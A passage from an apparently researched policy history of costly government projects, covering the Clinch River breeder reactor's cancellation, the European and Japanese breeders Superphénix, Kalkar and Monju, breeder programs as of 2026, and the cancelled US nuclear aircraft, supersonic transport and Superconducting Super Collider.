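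Electricity sales could not justify the plant, so its value depended on what engineers would learn from it. GAO argued that costs and revenues should not dominate a decision about research. It also advised in 1981 that Congress should build a demonstration breeder, though not necessarily this one, if it wanted nuclear power as a long-term option. Senator Daniel Evans of Washington supported Clinch River because carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was warming the planet, but ordinary reactors could also replace fossil fuels as long as uranium stayed cheap. The government's other breeder research would continue without Clinch River. Opponents pointed out that Energy Secretary Donald Hodel, who wanted the reactor, had admitted the country could manage without it. Experience with a design from the early 1970s was unlikely to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to companies that might build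 breeders after 2020.

Supporters also cited the money already spent as a reason to finish the plant. McClure told the Senate that abandoning the investment would be "one of the most foolish choices" it could make. He correctly said that senators should compare the cost of completing the plant with the cost of terminating it, but then counted the lost investment as another cost of stopping. He also pointed out that manufacturers had made more than 70 percent of the hardware. This was relevant because finished parts reduce the cost of completing the plant, but the official estimate already took them into account.

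The cost to complete kept rising anyway. The project had spent about $350 million by May 1977 and needed roughly $1.6 billion more. By the end of 1980 it had spent $1 billion and needed another $2.2 billion. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put spending at $1.66 billion and the remaining cost at $2.5 billion. Sokolski graphed the official forecasts for the Congressional Record and concluded that the reactor had always been seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. He exaggerated the cost in the early years, when the whole plant was expected to cost less than $2.1 billion, but the planned opening was about seven years away in 1972, 1977 and 1983.

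### A new alliance and the limits of Baker's support

Until 1981 most opponents were environmentalists and Democrats. Environmentalists feared the plutonium and the sodium coolant, and arms-control advocates feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Clinch River needed about six tons of plutonium for its first five years. The Energy Department planned to take most of it from the weapons stockpile and replace it later with plutonium from the reactor. Conservatives generally supported the project because they supported nuclear power.

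Sokolski joined the Heritage Foundation in 1981 and began testifying against the reactor while the foundation still supported it. By his account, he won over its research director by asking why Heritage wanted to build the country's most expensive public works project in the home state of Howard Baker. Baker, the Senate majority leader, was a moderate Republican whom the foundation detested. In 1982 Science reported a rumor that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for a tax increase, but Sokolski told the magazine that wasteful spending mattered more.

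In *That Clinches It*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader lists the other members of the alliance, including the National Taxpayers Union, several environmental organizations and his own group, Public Citizen. The members did not have to agree about breeders. Gordon Humphrey, the New Hampshire Republican who led the fight in the Senate, wanted to keep the government's other breeder research. He told fellow conservatives that they "do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative". Humphrey asked Congress only to stop wasting money, not to accept Carter's earlier argument that plutonium was too dangerous.

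Baker could usually find just enough votes in the Senate. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, recorded a Senate vote of 48 to 46 for the reactor in November 1981. Its *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982) gives the next year's result as 49 to 48. Senator William Proxmire, an opponent of the reactor, thought the project would have died long before without Baker.

Baker could not control the House. Its science committee had voted 22 to 18 against the reactor in 1981, with conservatives among the opponents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. In December 1982 the full House removed the money. The Senate restored it, but the final compromise banned permanent construction and major new equipment orders, and required the Energy Department to look for more private funding. In May 1983 the House voted 388 to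 1 to refuse further money unless industry paid a substantial share.

As the project's cost grew, the utilities' pledge had shrunk from more than half of the total to 8 percent, or about $340 million with interest. In *The Clinch River Folly*, Sokolski quotes an unnamed nuclear executive who said that utilities supported the project because it cost them almost nothing. They also saw it as a test of whether the government would give them the soft budget constraint they hoped for, by paying for anything nuclear, including their own mistakes.

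### The private financing plan

In August 1983 the Energy Department sent Congress a plan drawn up by the utilities' company, the Breeder Reactor Corporation. The government would pay $1.5 billion of the remaining $2.5 billion cost. Private lenders would supply $675 million, shareholders $150 million, and the utilities the $175 million they already owed. In 1990 the shareholders would replace the loans with $1.04 billion of 30-year bonds, repaid from electricity sales.

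The new investors would take almost no risk and would, in effect, be lending to the government. If electricity sales were too low to repay the bonds, the government would make up the difference. It would also cover every cost overrun, compensate shareholders if tax law changed, and return investors' money with interest if the project ended early for any reason. The Breeder Reactor Corporation had concluded that no significant "risk capital" would be available for the reactor.

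The Congressional Budget Office calculated that tax benefits would give shareholders a return of about 37 percent a year. In present value, the private financing plan would cost the government $248 million more than paying for everything itself. McClure objected that this comparison ignored existing contracts, which required the reactor to sell its power cheaply for five years to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company. The budget office had also tested that case, and found that the private plan would cost $59 million less if the cheap sales applied only under public funding. But Congress could remove the requirement under either plan, and private financing cost more in the office's other five variations.

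The plan would also have made the reactor much harder to cancel. Congress would have granted the whole $1.5 billion at once and given up its yearly vote on funding. The promise to repay investors would have raised the cost of cancellation by as much as $1 billion by 1990, protecting the project much as the treaty had protected Concorde.

### The vote and the end of the project

Baker's allies attached the plan to a supplementary spending bill. On October 26, 1983, Humphrey moved to set the plan aside, and the Senate agreed by 56 to 40. Since the December 1982 vote, the reactor had lost nine supporters and gained eight opponents. During the debate, Proxmire read a letter opposing the plan from a group of economists that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and James Tobin.

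Sokolski reports two other episodes from that year. An aide to a senator who supported the reactor told him that a film of a government safety test, in which molten sodium made concrete explode, had horrified staff and led several senators to change their votes. Sokolski does not name the aide, so the claim is hard to check. Freeman, by then on TVA's board, told Sokolski that Baker had privately begged him to make TVA's customers pay for the reactor, which Freeman refused to do.

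The Energy Department then asked whether it could spend about $47 million left over from earlier years on shutting the project down, which GAO had forbidden in 1977. The Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) concluded that it could, because the documents approved in 1976 allowed termination if there was too little money to carry on effectively. Carter could not use this clause because Congress was still providing funds. But Congress had set aside nothing for 1984, and after the Senate vote the department could reasonably expect nothing more. GAO acknowledged that Congress had never clearly ordered a shutdown, but it considered the lack of money sufficient.

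On December 15, regulators ended the licensing process. The government kept two smaller fast reactors running for research, one in Washington State until 1992 and the other in Idaho until 1994. Cochran and his coauthors think that American breeder development essentially ended with Clinch River, and that weapons concerns and poor economics did more to end it than fear of accidents.

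## Superphénix, Kalkar and Monju: breeder reactors in Europe and Japan

After Congress gave up on Clinch River, governments in Europe and Japan kept building breeders. In 1985, France completed Superphénix, east of Lyon, and West Germany completed a smaller reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Japan started up a third, Monju, in 1994. All three failed as power plants. Superphénix produced less than 7 percent of the electricity it could have, Monju ran for about 250 days in 22 years, and Kalkar never ran at all. Even so, governments took between six and 21 years to abandon each one after its first serious setback.

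### Superphénix

At 1,240 megawatts, Superphénix was the largest breeder ever built. Marth (1993), in *The Story of the European Fast Reactor Cooperation*, traces it to an agreement of December 1973 between three electricity companies: EDF of France and ENEL of Italy, both state-owned, and RWE of West Germany. They planned one large breeder in France and another in West Germany, though they never built the German one. A new company, NERSA, would own the French reactor, with EDF holding 51 percent, ENEL 33 percent and RWE 16 percent. RWE would hold the majority in the German reactor, so France and West Germany each had a reason to support the other's project.

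The French government left little opportunity to reconsider Superphénix. *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (Schneider, 2009) reports that the public inquiry lasted one month. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing approved the reactor in April 1976, and work on the site began at once, a year before the government formally authorized it. In July 1977 about 50,000 people demonstrated nearby, and police grenades killed a teacher. Three days later the industry minister announced that construction would continue. André Giraud, who headed France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), had forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000.

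Superphénix's construction costs rose by 80 percent, to 26 billion francs. It cost 2.3 to 2.6 times as much per unit of capacity as the ordinary reactors France was building at the time.

Operators connected the plant to the grid in January 1986. In March 1987 sodium began to leak from the steel tank that fuel passed through when entering and leaving the reactor, and about 25 cubic meters escaped within a month. An outer wall, which the original design had lacked, caught it. The designers had chosen the wrong steel, and engineers could not repair the tank. They took 10 months to devise another way of moving the fuel and 13 more to get it approved. Novatome, which supplied the reactor, had laid off 430 of its 750 staff in 1985 because it could not bill NERSA for its work until the plant entered commercial operation. When the tank leaked, NERSA found that the specialist who managed the tank's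 database had left.

The reactor restarted in April 1989. In July 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the sodium, which took eight months to purify, and in December heavy snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall. French and Swiss opponents had challenged the restart license in court, and in May 1991 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled it. The government ordered expert reports and a second public inquiry, and issued a new license only in July 1994. A leak of argon gas then caused another long shutdown. The reactor restarted for the last time in September 1995 and ran until its operators stopped it for maintenance on December 24, 1996.

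In February 1997 the Conseil d'État annulled the new license as well. That June the Socialist Lionel Jospin became prime minister in a coalition with the Greens, who had put closing Superphénix first in their election program. On June 19 Jospin told parliament that France would abandon the reactor. NERSA's president put the total cost, including future clean-up, at 65 billion francs, or about $14 billion in 2007 dollars.

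The government could have closed Superphénix much earlier, since it controlled both the license and EDF, but it had partners to consider and wanted independence from imported fuel. Giscard d'Estaing compared the energy that breeders could extract from French uranium to the oil reserves of Saudi Arabia. France had also built large plants at La Hague to separate plutonium from used fuel, and breeders were supposed to consume that plutonium. In 1997 the plants separated about 17 tons of it, roughly as much as all French breeders had ever used. France kept reprocessing after Superphénix closed and used plutonium in ordinary reactors instead.

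Some of EDF's managers privately wanted the reactor closed. Schneider, a longtime critic of the industry who advised the environment ministry from 1998, reports that one of EDF's top five directors asked him to tell the minister, Dominique Voynet, that she had a lot of support inside the company. No second witness confirms the conversation, but EDF had good reason to want to stop, because it was paying 38 billion of the 65 billion francs.

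### Kalkar

In 1972, utilities from West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands ordered SNR-300, a 300-megawatt reactor at Kalkar. Construction began the next year. German states handle nuclear licensing under federal supervision, so the owners needed a permit from North Rhine-Westphalia, a coal-mining state.

Work slowed from 1976, when the state's licensing authority in effect required the plant to withstand a violent meltdown of its core. The Federal Constitutional Court then spent a year considering whether German law allowed breeders at all, and ruled in August 1978 that it did. In December the federal parliament set up an inquiry, which lasted almost four years and left the project nearly dormant. A new federal government revived it in October 1982, and as many as 3,300 people worked on the site. By May 1985 they had finished the reactor and filled it with sodium, and manufacturers had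 made the fuel.

The Social Democrats won an absolute majority in the state that year. They favored coal, and leading members opposed starting the reactor. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, the national party resolved to end nuclear power in Germany within ten years. State officials argued that Kalkar resembled Chernobyl because both reactors contained material that could burn and could become more reactive under certain conditions. A German advisory committee and a group of foreign experts rejected the comparison and found the design safe.

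In April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, ordered the state to resume licensing. The state sued, and lost in May 1990. One week later it announced a detailed study of evacuation plans, a subject on which the federal government could not give it orders. Marth, who worked on breeders at the Karlsruhe research center, expected the state to keep finding new topics to study.

The state could therefore block the reactor without winning the argument about its safety, as long as somebody else paid for the delay. By autumn 1990 the project needed more money for its 500 remaining staff and was no closer to a permit. On March 20, 1991, the builder, the utilities and the federal research minister agreed to abandon the project. The reactor had cost about 7 billion marks. A Dutch businessman later bought the site and turned it into an amusement park.

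### Monju

Monju was a 280-megawatt reactor on the coast of Fukui Prefecture. A state corporation built and ran it, and it first supplied electricity in August 1995. That December the casing of a thermometer broke off inside a sodium pipe, and about 640 kilograms of sodium leaked and burned. The fire released no radiation because the sodium in this secondary circuit was not radioactive. The operator then hid video footage that showed how bad the damage was, and the discovery of this cover-up harmed public trust more than the fire had.

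Monju stayed shut for more than 14 years. In 2003 a high court ruled that the original permit was invalid because the government had not examined the reactor's safety properly, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2005. By custom, though not by law, the operator also needed the agreement of Fukui's governor. The operator restarted the reactor in May 2010. That August a 3.3-ton fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel, and engineers did not get it out until the following June.

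After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan created a more independent nuclear regulator. Its inspectors found that Monju's operator had failed to check about 10,000 pieces of equipment on time, and in 2013 the regulator prohibited preparations for a restart. In November 2015 it told the science minister to find another organization to run the reactor. The ministry could not find one, and on December 21, 2016, the government decided to decommission Monju.

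By then Japan had spent more than 1 trillion yen (about $9 billion) on it. Keeping the reactor idle cost around 20 billion yen a year, partly because the sodium had to stay hot enough to remain liquid. The government estimated that restarting the reactor and running it for several years would cost at least 540 billion yen, and that dismantling it would cost 375 billion.

Restarting Monju would cost 540 billion yen more than closing it, not the 165 billion yen those figures might suggest, because Japan would have to dismantle the reactor eventually either way. Restarting would delay the dismantling bill, which could offset some of that cost. In any single year, though, spending 20 billion yen to wait looked cheap compared with paying for closure.

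Closing Monju also threatened other commitments. Japan owned about 47 tons of separated plutonium in 2016, and under successive national energy plans, breeders would eventually use it. The country was also building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north. The region's leaders had accepted used fuel there on the understanding that it would be recycled, and could demand its removal if the national government gave up on recycling. Fukui's governor objected to losing Monju, and the national government promised to build a new research reactor on the site.

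### How long each lasted

| | Superphénix | Kalkar | Monju |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | 1976 | 1973 | 1985 |
| First chain reaction | September 1985 | Never | April 1994 |
| First serious setback | Sodium leak, March 1987 | Finished without a permit to run, May 1985 | Sodium fire, December 1995 |
| Decision to end it | June 1997 | March 1991 | December 2016 |
| Time from setback to decision | 10 years | 6 years | 21 years |
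| Cost | 65 billion francs, with clean-up | About 7 billion marks | More than 1 trillion yen, before dismantling |

Counting from the parliamentary inquiry of December 1978 would make Kalkar's six years 12, still much less than Monju's total.

The differences among the three projects fit the number of bodies that could withhold approval or money from each. Kalkar needed a permit from a hostile state government and money from several owners. Opponents of Superphénix twice persuaded a court to annul its license, but the national government could issue another, and did so once. Until 2012, Monju's funder, operator and regulator all belonged to a national government that wanted breeders. Monju ended four years after Japan gave the regulator more independence. Three reactors are too few to prove that this explains the differences, and Chernobyl and Fukushima also turned voters against nuclear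 power.

### Were they worth it as research or insurance?

Supporters of breeders think these reactors should be judged as prototypes, by what engineers learned from them, rather than as power stations. They also see breeders as insurance, since a country with working breeders could survive an interruption in its uranium supply. CNE2 (2025), the commission that evaluates French research on nuclear waste, calls sodium-cooled fast reactors "an insurance against dependence" in a chapter title. École de Guerre Économique (2025), a Paris school of economic intelligence, argues that closing Superphénix and dropping its planned successor sealed the decline of a great French industrial program. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, says in *Fast Neutron Reactors* that Superphénix was closed on "political grounds".

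The complaint about politics is partly justified. France closed Superphénix in June 1997 because the Greens were in the coalition, and the reactor had just had its best year. In 1996 it produced almost half of its lifetime output of 8.2 terawatt-hours, while its operators were still raising its power in stages.

But even in 1996, its best year, Superphénix produced little electricity. By Schneider's figures, it produced about 3.65 terawatt-hours in 1995 and 1996 together, only a third of what it could produce in a single year at full power. Even if all of that had come in 1996, it would have been worth about 0.9 billion francs at the French Court of Auditors' price of 0.25 francs per kilowatt-hour. The court put operating costs at 1.7 billion francs a year. To cover them, Superphénix would have had to run at about 63 percent of capacity, slightly better than its smaller predecessor, Phénix,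 had averaged up to 1988. The construction costs were sunk and France would have to pay for clean-up in any case, so neither affected the choice. On electricity alone, closing the plant was right unless it improved a great deal. Any government that wanted to keep it would also have needed to license it a third time.

Research could still have justified the loss, and Superphénix was about to begin a program on destroying long-lived nuclear waste when it closed. But engineers can learn only a limited amount from an idle reactor, and they learned more from Phénix at a lower cost. Phénix cost about $880 million to build in 2008 dollars, compared with $9.5 billion for Superphénix, and its builders exceeded their estimate by less than 10 percent. It ran from 1973 to 2009, and France recycled its plutonium into new fuel several times. Operating Phénix also revealed a problem when its power suddenly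 dropped on four occasions in 1989 and 1990, each time rebounding above the starting level within a fraction of a second. Researchers spent 200 person-years on the problem without finding a definite cause.

Engineers learned much less about running a breeder from Kalkar and Monju. Kalkar's builders gained experience of construction and licensing, but Germany built no later breeder where they could use it. Monju's operator gained two decades of experience maintaining a sodium system, but maintained it badly.

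The reactors were expensive insurance. Cochran and colleagues consider it optimistic to assume that a breeder would cost only 25 percent more to build than an ordinary reactor. Even on that assumption, and even if recycling the plutonium cost nothing, they calculate that uranium would have to cost more than $520 a kilogram before the fuel savings covered the extra construction cost.

A country worried about its supply could also stockpile uranium. At $130 a kilogram, the $14 billion that Superphénix cost would have bought about 108,000 tons, enough to run all of France's reactors for roughly nine years. Buying that much at once would have raised the price, but France could have spread the purchases over the decades it spent on breeders. The case for breeders as insurance is stronger over a century than over a decade, because no affordable stockpile would last a century. That case supports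 keeping a design team and a small test reactor more clearly than building a 1,240-megawatt plant in 1976.

### What countries spent

No complete account of breeder spending exists. The mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported spending about $50 billion in government funds on nuclear fission research between 1974 and 2007, but did not separate breeders from other reactors. France reported only $1 billion of that total, a figure Cochran and colleagues consider obviously incomplete. The French figure below comes from Schneider and covers an earlier period.

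| Country | Spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France | $17 billion | Breeder program, 1960–1986 |
| United States | $15 billion | All fission research, including breeders, 1974–2007 |
| Japan | $12 billion | All fission research, including breeders, 1974–2007 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | $12 billion | Breeder program, estimated |
| United Kingdom | $8 billion | All fission research, including breeders, 1974–2007 |
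| Germany | $6 billion | All fission research, including breeders, 1974–2007 |
| Italy | $5 billion | All fission research, including breeders, 1974–2007 |

The French figure is in 2008 dollars and the OECD figures are in 2007 dollars.

### Breeder programs in 2026

France has stopped and restarted its program since Superphénix. In 2010 the government began paying for the design of ASTRID, a 600-megawatt reactor, and scheduled a decision on construction for 2019. It approved about €1 billion in all. In 2018 it proposed a much smaller reactor to save money, and in 2019 the CEA shelved the project before construction began. Because the work was divided into stages, France could stop after spending a small fraction of what Superphénix cost.

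In March 2026 the government's Nuclear Policy Council launched another program, which aims to end the need for uranium imports by 2100. World Nuclear News' *French ministerial council reiterates need for nuclear revival* reports that the program will begin with a four-year study, and that by 2030 the government will then consider whether to start building a fast reactor.

Private companies are also designing fast reactors in France, with some public support. One of them, Naarea, was founded in 2020 and received a €10 million state grant. It sought bankruptcy protection in September 2025 and went into liquidation in January 2026, after a planned takeover collapsed. Naarea had not built a reactor, so it had far less to abandon than NERSA did.

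After giving up Monju, Japan planned to rely on ASTRID, but it lost that option in 2019. Japan has also postponed its own demonstration reactor. The World Nuclear Association expected Joyo, a small test reactor that has been idle since 2007, to restart in the 2026 fiscal year.

India achieved a first chain reaction in its 500-megawatt prototype breeder on April 6, 2026. Construction began in 2004, with operation planned for 2010. The estimated cost has risen from 34.9 billion rupees to 81.8 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). The plant that will recycle the reactor's fuel was originally due to be finished in 2014, and India now expects to open it in December 2029.

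Russia has had the most success. Its 600-megawatt BN-600 has supplied electricity since 1980, and the larger BN-800 since the mid-2010s. Russia licensed a 1,220-megawatt successor in 2025 and plans to start building it around 2027. The BN-600 shows that engineers can keep a large sodium-cooled reactor running for decades despite leaks and fires. It is weaker evidence for breeding, because it runs mainly on enriched uranium rather than plutonium.

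China is expanding its breeder program fastest. It started the first of two 600-megawatt reactors at Xiapu, on the southeast coast, in mid-2023. Zhang found that the reactor was running at low power and had not been connected to the grid by that October (*China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor*, 2023). The World Nuclear Association's database entry for the reactor, *Xiapu 1*, lists no electricity from it. China expected to start the second reactor in 2026.

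China has also built plants to supply its breeder reactors with plutonium. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, infers from satellite images of steam that the first large plant was working by mid-2025. At full capacity it would separate about two tons of plutonium a year, twice what the second reactor needs. China has completed another plant of the same size and is building a third. Zhang expects China's civilian plutonium stock to reach several times its military stock of about three tons. China stopped reporting its civilian holdings to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2017, so other governments cannot easily tell how much it has.

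## Three American programs that were cancelled: the nuclear aircraft, the supersonic transport and the Super Collider

Concorde and the breeder reactors continued for years after they were no longer justified. But the United States government cancelled three large programs before finishing them: a nuclear-powered aircraft, a supersonic airliner and a particle accelerator called the Superconducting Super Collider. Each had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. These cancellations show that governments can stop large projects, although the nuclear aircraft program lasted 15 years and the House of Representatives briefly revived the airliner.

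### The nuclear aircraft, 1946 to 1961

The Air Force wanted a bomber that could reach any target in the world and return without refueling. In 1946 it began paying for studies of an aircraft driven by a nuclear reactor, and the AEC, the agency that later planned Clinch River, eventually paid about half the cost. A 1948 study predicted that the aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the program.

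GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* describes the rival engines that two companies worked on. In General Electric's engine, a compressor forced air straight through the reactor, which heated it before it shot out of the exhaust. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to radiators inside a jet engine. The crew needed heavy shielding against radiation. General Electric's design was simpler and further along, but its large reactor needed a large shield. Pratt & Whitney's reactor could be smaller, but the company had never built one.

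By January 1956 General Electric had run a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor. Convair, an aircraft maker, made 47 test flights with a plane that carried a small reactor for radiation experiments. The reactor did not power the plane, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

The government repeatedly cut back the nuclear aircraft program without ending it. The program had eight sets of objectives between 1952 and 1961, according to GAO. In spring 1953 the Air Force cancelled its planned test aircraft, but by December it was urging the AEC to speed up the work. In December 1956, after a meeting with President Dwight Eisenhower, officials cancelled a supersonic nuclear bomber because the available reactor materials would have made it too heavy and limited its supersonic range. They kept the reactor research, and by April 1957 the Air Force was planning test flights again.

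After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee urged Eisenhower to support the nuclear aircraft. He refused to approve an early demonstration flight, saying it would delay a useful military aircraft. In February 1959 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wanted the aircraft, complained that the government was spending $150 million a year on a "holding operation" to avoid difficult decisions.

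A crash could also have scattered radioactive material. In December 1957 a committee on hazards advised against test flights over the continental United States if a crash could release a significant amount, and recommended flying over the ocean from a coastal or island base. The Air Force had planned to use the AEC's reactor site in Idaho, but in December 1958 the AEC decided not to allow test flights from any of its sites. It did not tell the Pentagon until the following September. In February 1960 the Pentagon was still studying where to put a base.

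Meanwhile, the Air Force had found other ways to reach distant targets. It had begun work on ballistic missiles at about the same time as the nuclear aircraft, and by 1959 it was putting them into service. Conventional bombers had improved too. That year Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, wrote that the nuclear aircraft was at least four years from flight, with an engine that could "just barely fly", and that the military could not rely on one before about 1970. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to continue the program but could not name a mission that required a nuclear aircraft.

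Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the nuclear aircraft's funding and paid for only one of its two engines, without choosing which. On March 28 President Kennedy told Congress that he would end work on both. He said that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion and that a useful military aircraft was still a remote prospect. Two days later the Atomic Energy Commission told the engine companies that it would not continue the work after their contracts expired on April 30.

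The program cost $1.04 billion up to June 1961, including the first three months of winding up. More than 7,000 people had been working for the contractors. Some stayed on, because the AEC budgeted about $20 million for the next year's research on reactors and heat-resistant materials. The government had also spent $17 million on facilities that it hardly used, including an $8 million test building in Idaho that was used only for storage until the AEC assigned it to a space reactor project.

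GAO thought the nuclear aircraft program was too complicated to succeed while its goals kept changing. York blamed the rush to fly, which he thought had left too little money to develop a better reactor. Steadier management might have produced an aircraft, but the Air Force would still have had missiles that could do much the same job.

### The supersonic transport, 1963 to 1971

In June 1963 Pan American took options on six Concordes, and the next day Kennedy announced that the United States would build its own supersonic airliner. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), the government hoped for an aircraft that would carry 298 passengers at 1,800 miles per hour, compared with 112 at about 1,400 miles per hour for Concorde. Air friction at the higher speed would overheat aluminum, so the designers chose titanium.

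No manufacturer would pay the full cost of developing the supersonic transport. Kennedy offered up to $750 million, three-quarters of an expected $1 billion, and asked industry for the rest. Supporters thought this would discourage waste and show whether the companies believed in the aircraft. Within two weeks, four leading manufacturers said they probably could not take part on those terms. Opponents concluded that the aircraft was a bad investment. The government gave way and agreed to pay 90 percent when Boeing and General Electric won the development contracts in December 1966. Airlines later added $58.5 million under contracts that ruled out any refund.

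Boeing had won the design competition with a wing that swung back for high-speed flight. The mechanism proved too heavy and complex, according to HistoryLink, and in October 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing much like the one in Lockheed's losing design. The change would make the aircraft's sonic boom about 40 percent more intense. By then the expected price of each aircraft had risen from $10–15 million to $37 million.

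Suisman writes in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the campaign against the airliner. Until 1966 the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg ran that campaign largely alone, but it later became a broad movement. By 1970 environmentalists feared other external harms as well: airport noise, changes to the climate, and damage to the ozone layer that would cause more skin cancer. Many economists opposed the airliner because they doubted it would be profitable.

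President Richard Nixon wanted to continue the supersonic transport program and personally lobbied undecided senators. In March 1971 the House voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46, as *Senate Defeats SST* reports. But in May the House voted to continue the program with the money meant for closing it. The Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), and that decision was final.

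A newspaper editorial from that spring, *Supersonic flight*, put spending so far at $860 million. Estimates for completing the prototypes ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. Congress provided $97.3 million to end the program, most of which repaid Boeing and General Electric for their share of the costs. It also returned the airlines' $58.5 million, despite the terms of their contracts, which brought the cost of termination to about $156 million. If the lowest estimate was right, completing the prototypes would have cost only $44 million more than stopping, which may help explain why the House changed its mind.

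But airlines could not have run a service with prototypes, and someone would still have had to pay for production. Supporters tried to continue with private money in 1971 but could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or lenders. The refunds also undid the purpose of sharing the cost, because the companies had put up their own money partly to show faith in the aircraft, and taxpayers gave it back when the program failed.

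The cancellation of the supersonic transport led to 7,500 layoffs during a slump in the aerospace industry. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued research on supersonic flight. In 1976 the FAA's head expected an American supersonic airliner between 1990 and 1995, but none appeared.

Supporters had argued since 1960 that without a supersonic airliner the United States would lose its lead in aviation, along with jobs and exports. Bugos found that the government set the pace of its program according to the progress of Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. The United States lost the race, but this did it very little harm. The Tu-144 flew first, in December 1968, but carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. No airline outside Britain and France bought Concorde, and most airlines bought large subsonic jets, including Boeing's 747, which Pan American had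 begun ordering in 1966. In 1973 a congressional subcommittee concluded that Concorde did not threaten American jobs, exports or leadership in aviation. Supporters of the American program had greatly overestimated how many people would pay to fly faster.

### The Superconducting Super Collider, 1987 to 1993

The Super Collider was planned as a machine for basic physics. Magnets would have steered two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometer underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas, and made them collide. Physicists hoped to use it to discover the Higgs boson, a predicted particle that would help explain why other particles have mass.

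The Department of Energy's cost estimate for the Super Collider grew from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1993), and was approaching $11 billion by 1993. The historian Michael Riordan (2016) estimates that building a new laboratory in Texas, rather than extending Fermilab, an existing one near Chicago, added about $2 billion. But he doubts that the department could have given such a valuable project to Illinois without a contest. Reason's *Political Science* reports that states had lobbied for the project for four years, attracted by 4,500 construction jobs and an initial staff of 3,000.

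President Ronald Reagan's administration had started the Super Collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, so it could offer other countries only a junior role, and they contributed little. GAO's *Federal Research* (April 1992) nevertheless predicted that funding would become more secure as the government spent more, even if costs rose and foreign money did not arrive. Within a few months, the House voted to end the project.

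A 1990 law had capped the total that Congress could appropriate each year, so the collider had to compete for money with other programs, often energy and water projects in the same bill. In June 1993 the House again voted to end the project, by 280 to 150. Negotiators from the House and Senate restored the money, but on October 19 the House rejected their compromise by 282 to 143. Two days later, the negotiators agreed to close the project. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports that President Bill Clinton signed the bill and called the decision "a serious loss" to science.

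Many newly elected members had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993). Without their votes, the House would still have rejected it by about 200 to 110. In 1989 the House had supported construction by 331 to 92. Many longer-serving members must therefore have changed their minds as the cost rose and the deficit became a bigger political issue.

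In the same week of June 1993 that it voted against the collider, the House kept the space station by a single vote, as AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports. The station cost much more than the collider and had many of the same problems, but it supported more jobs in more parts of the country and had foreign partners. The collider had also lost one of its strongest supporters, President George H. W. Bush, who considered Texas his home state and had left office in January.

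By the time Congress stopped the Super Collider, it had cost about $2 billion, including Texas's contribution, and needed about $9 billion more. The Energy Department first guessed that closing it could cost $1.1 billion. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) reports that by March 1994 the department had reduced its estimate to $568 million, including $173 million to settle with subcontractors and $78 million in severance. The estimate excluded the $539 million that Texas wanted back. Laid-off workers who qualified received 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued insurance.

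The department ended all but two of 1,278 subcontracts. It let those two continue because finishing them was cheaper than cancelling them. One would have cost another $544,000 to finish and $632,000 to cancel. Consultants advised the department to let the tunnel fill with water, since refilling it with earth would cost more. Texas suggested using the site for superconductor research, a computing center or cancer treatment. In 2012 a chemical company bought the main buildings.

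Congress's decision to cancel the collider is harder to judge than the cancellation of the aircraft, because nobody can put a price on a discovery in basic physics. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition in the House, called the collider "good science" that the country could not afford. Some physicists had hoped that ending it would free money for other research, but the American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that this did not happen. American particle physicists joined the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, where researchers announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

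### What made cancellation possible

The financial case for stopping was clearer for these three programs than it had been for Concorde. The table compares them with Clinch River and with Britain's half of Concorde in 1964.

| Project | Already spent | Cost to complete | Termination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft, 1961 | $1 billion | At least $1 billion, for a first test flight | Probably small, as the AEC's engine contracts had a month left |
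| Supersonic transport, 1971 | $0.86 billion | $0.2–1 billion, for prototypes only | $0.16 billion |
| Super Collider, 1993 | $2 billion | About $9 billion | $0.57 billion, plus any settlement with Texas |
| Clinch River, 1983 | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.25–0.42 billion |
| Concorde, Britain's half, 1964 | Little | About £0.13 billion | £0.13–0.2 billion, if France sued and won |

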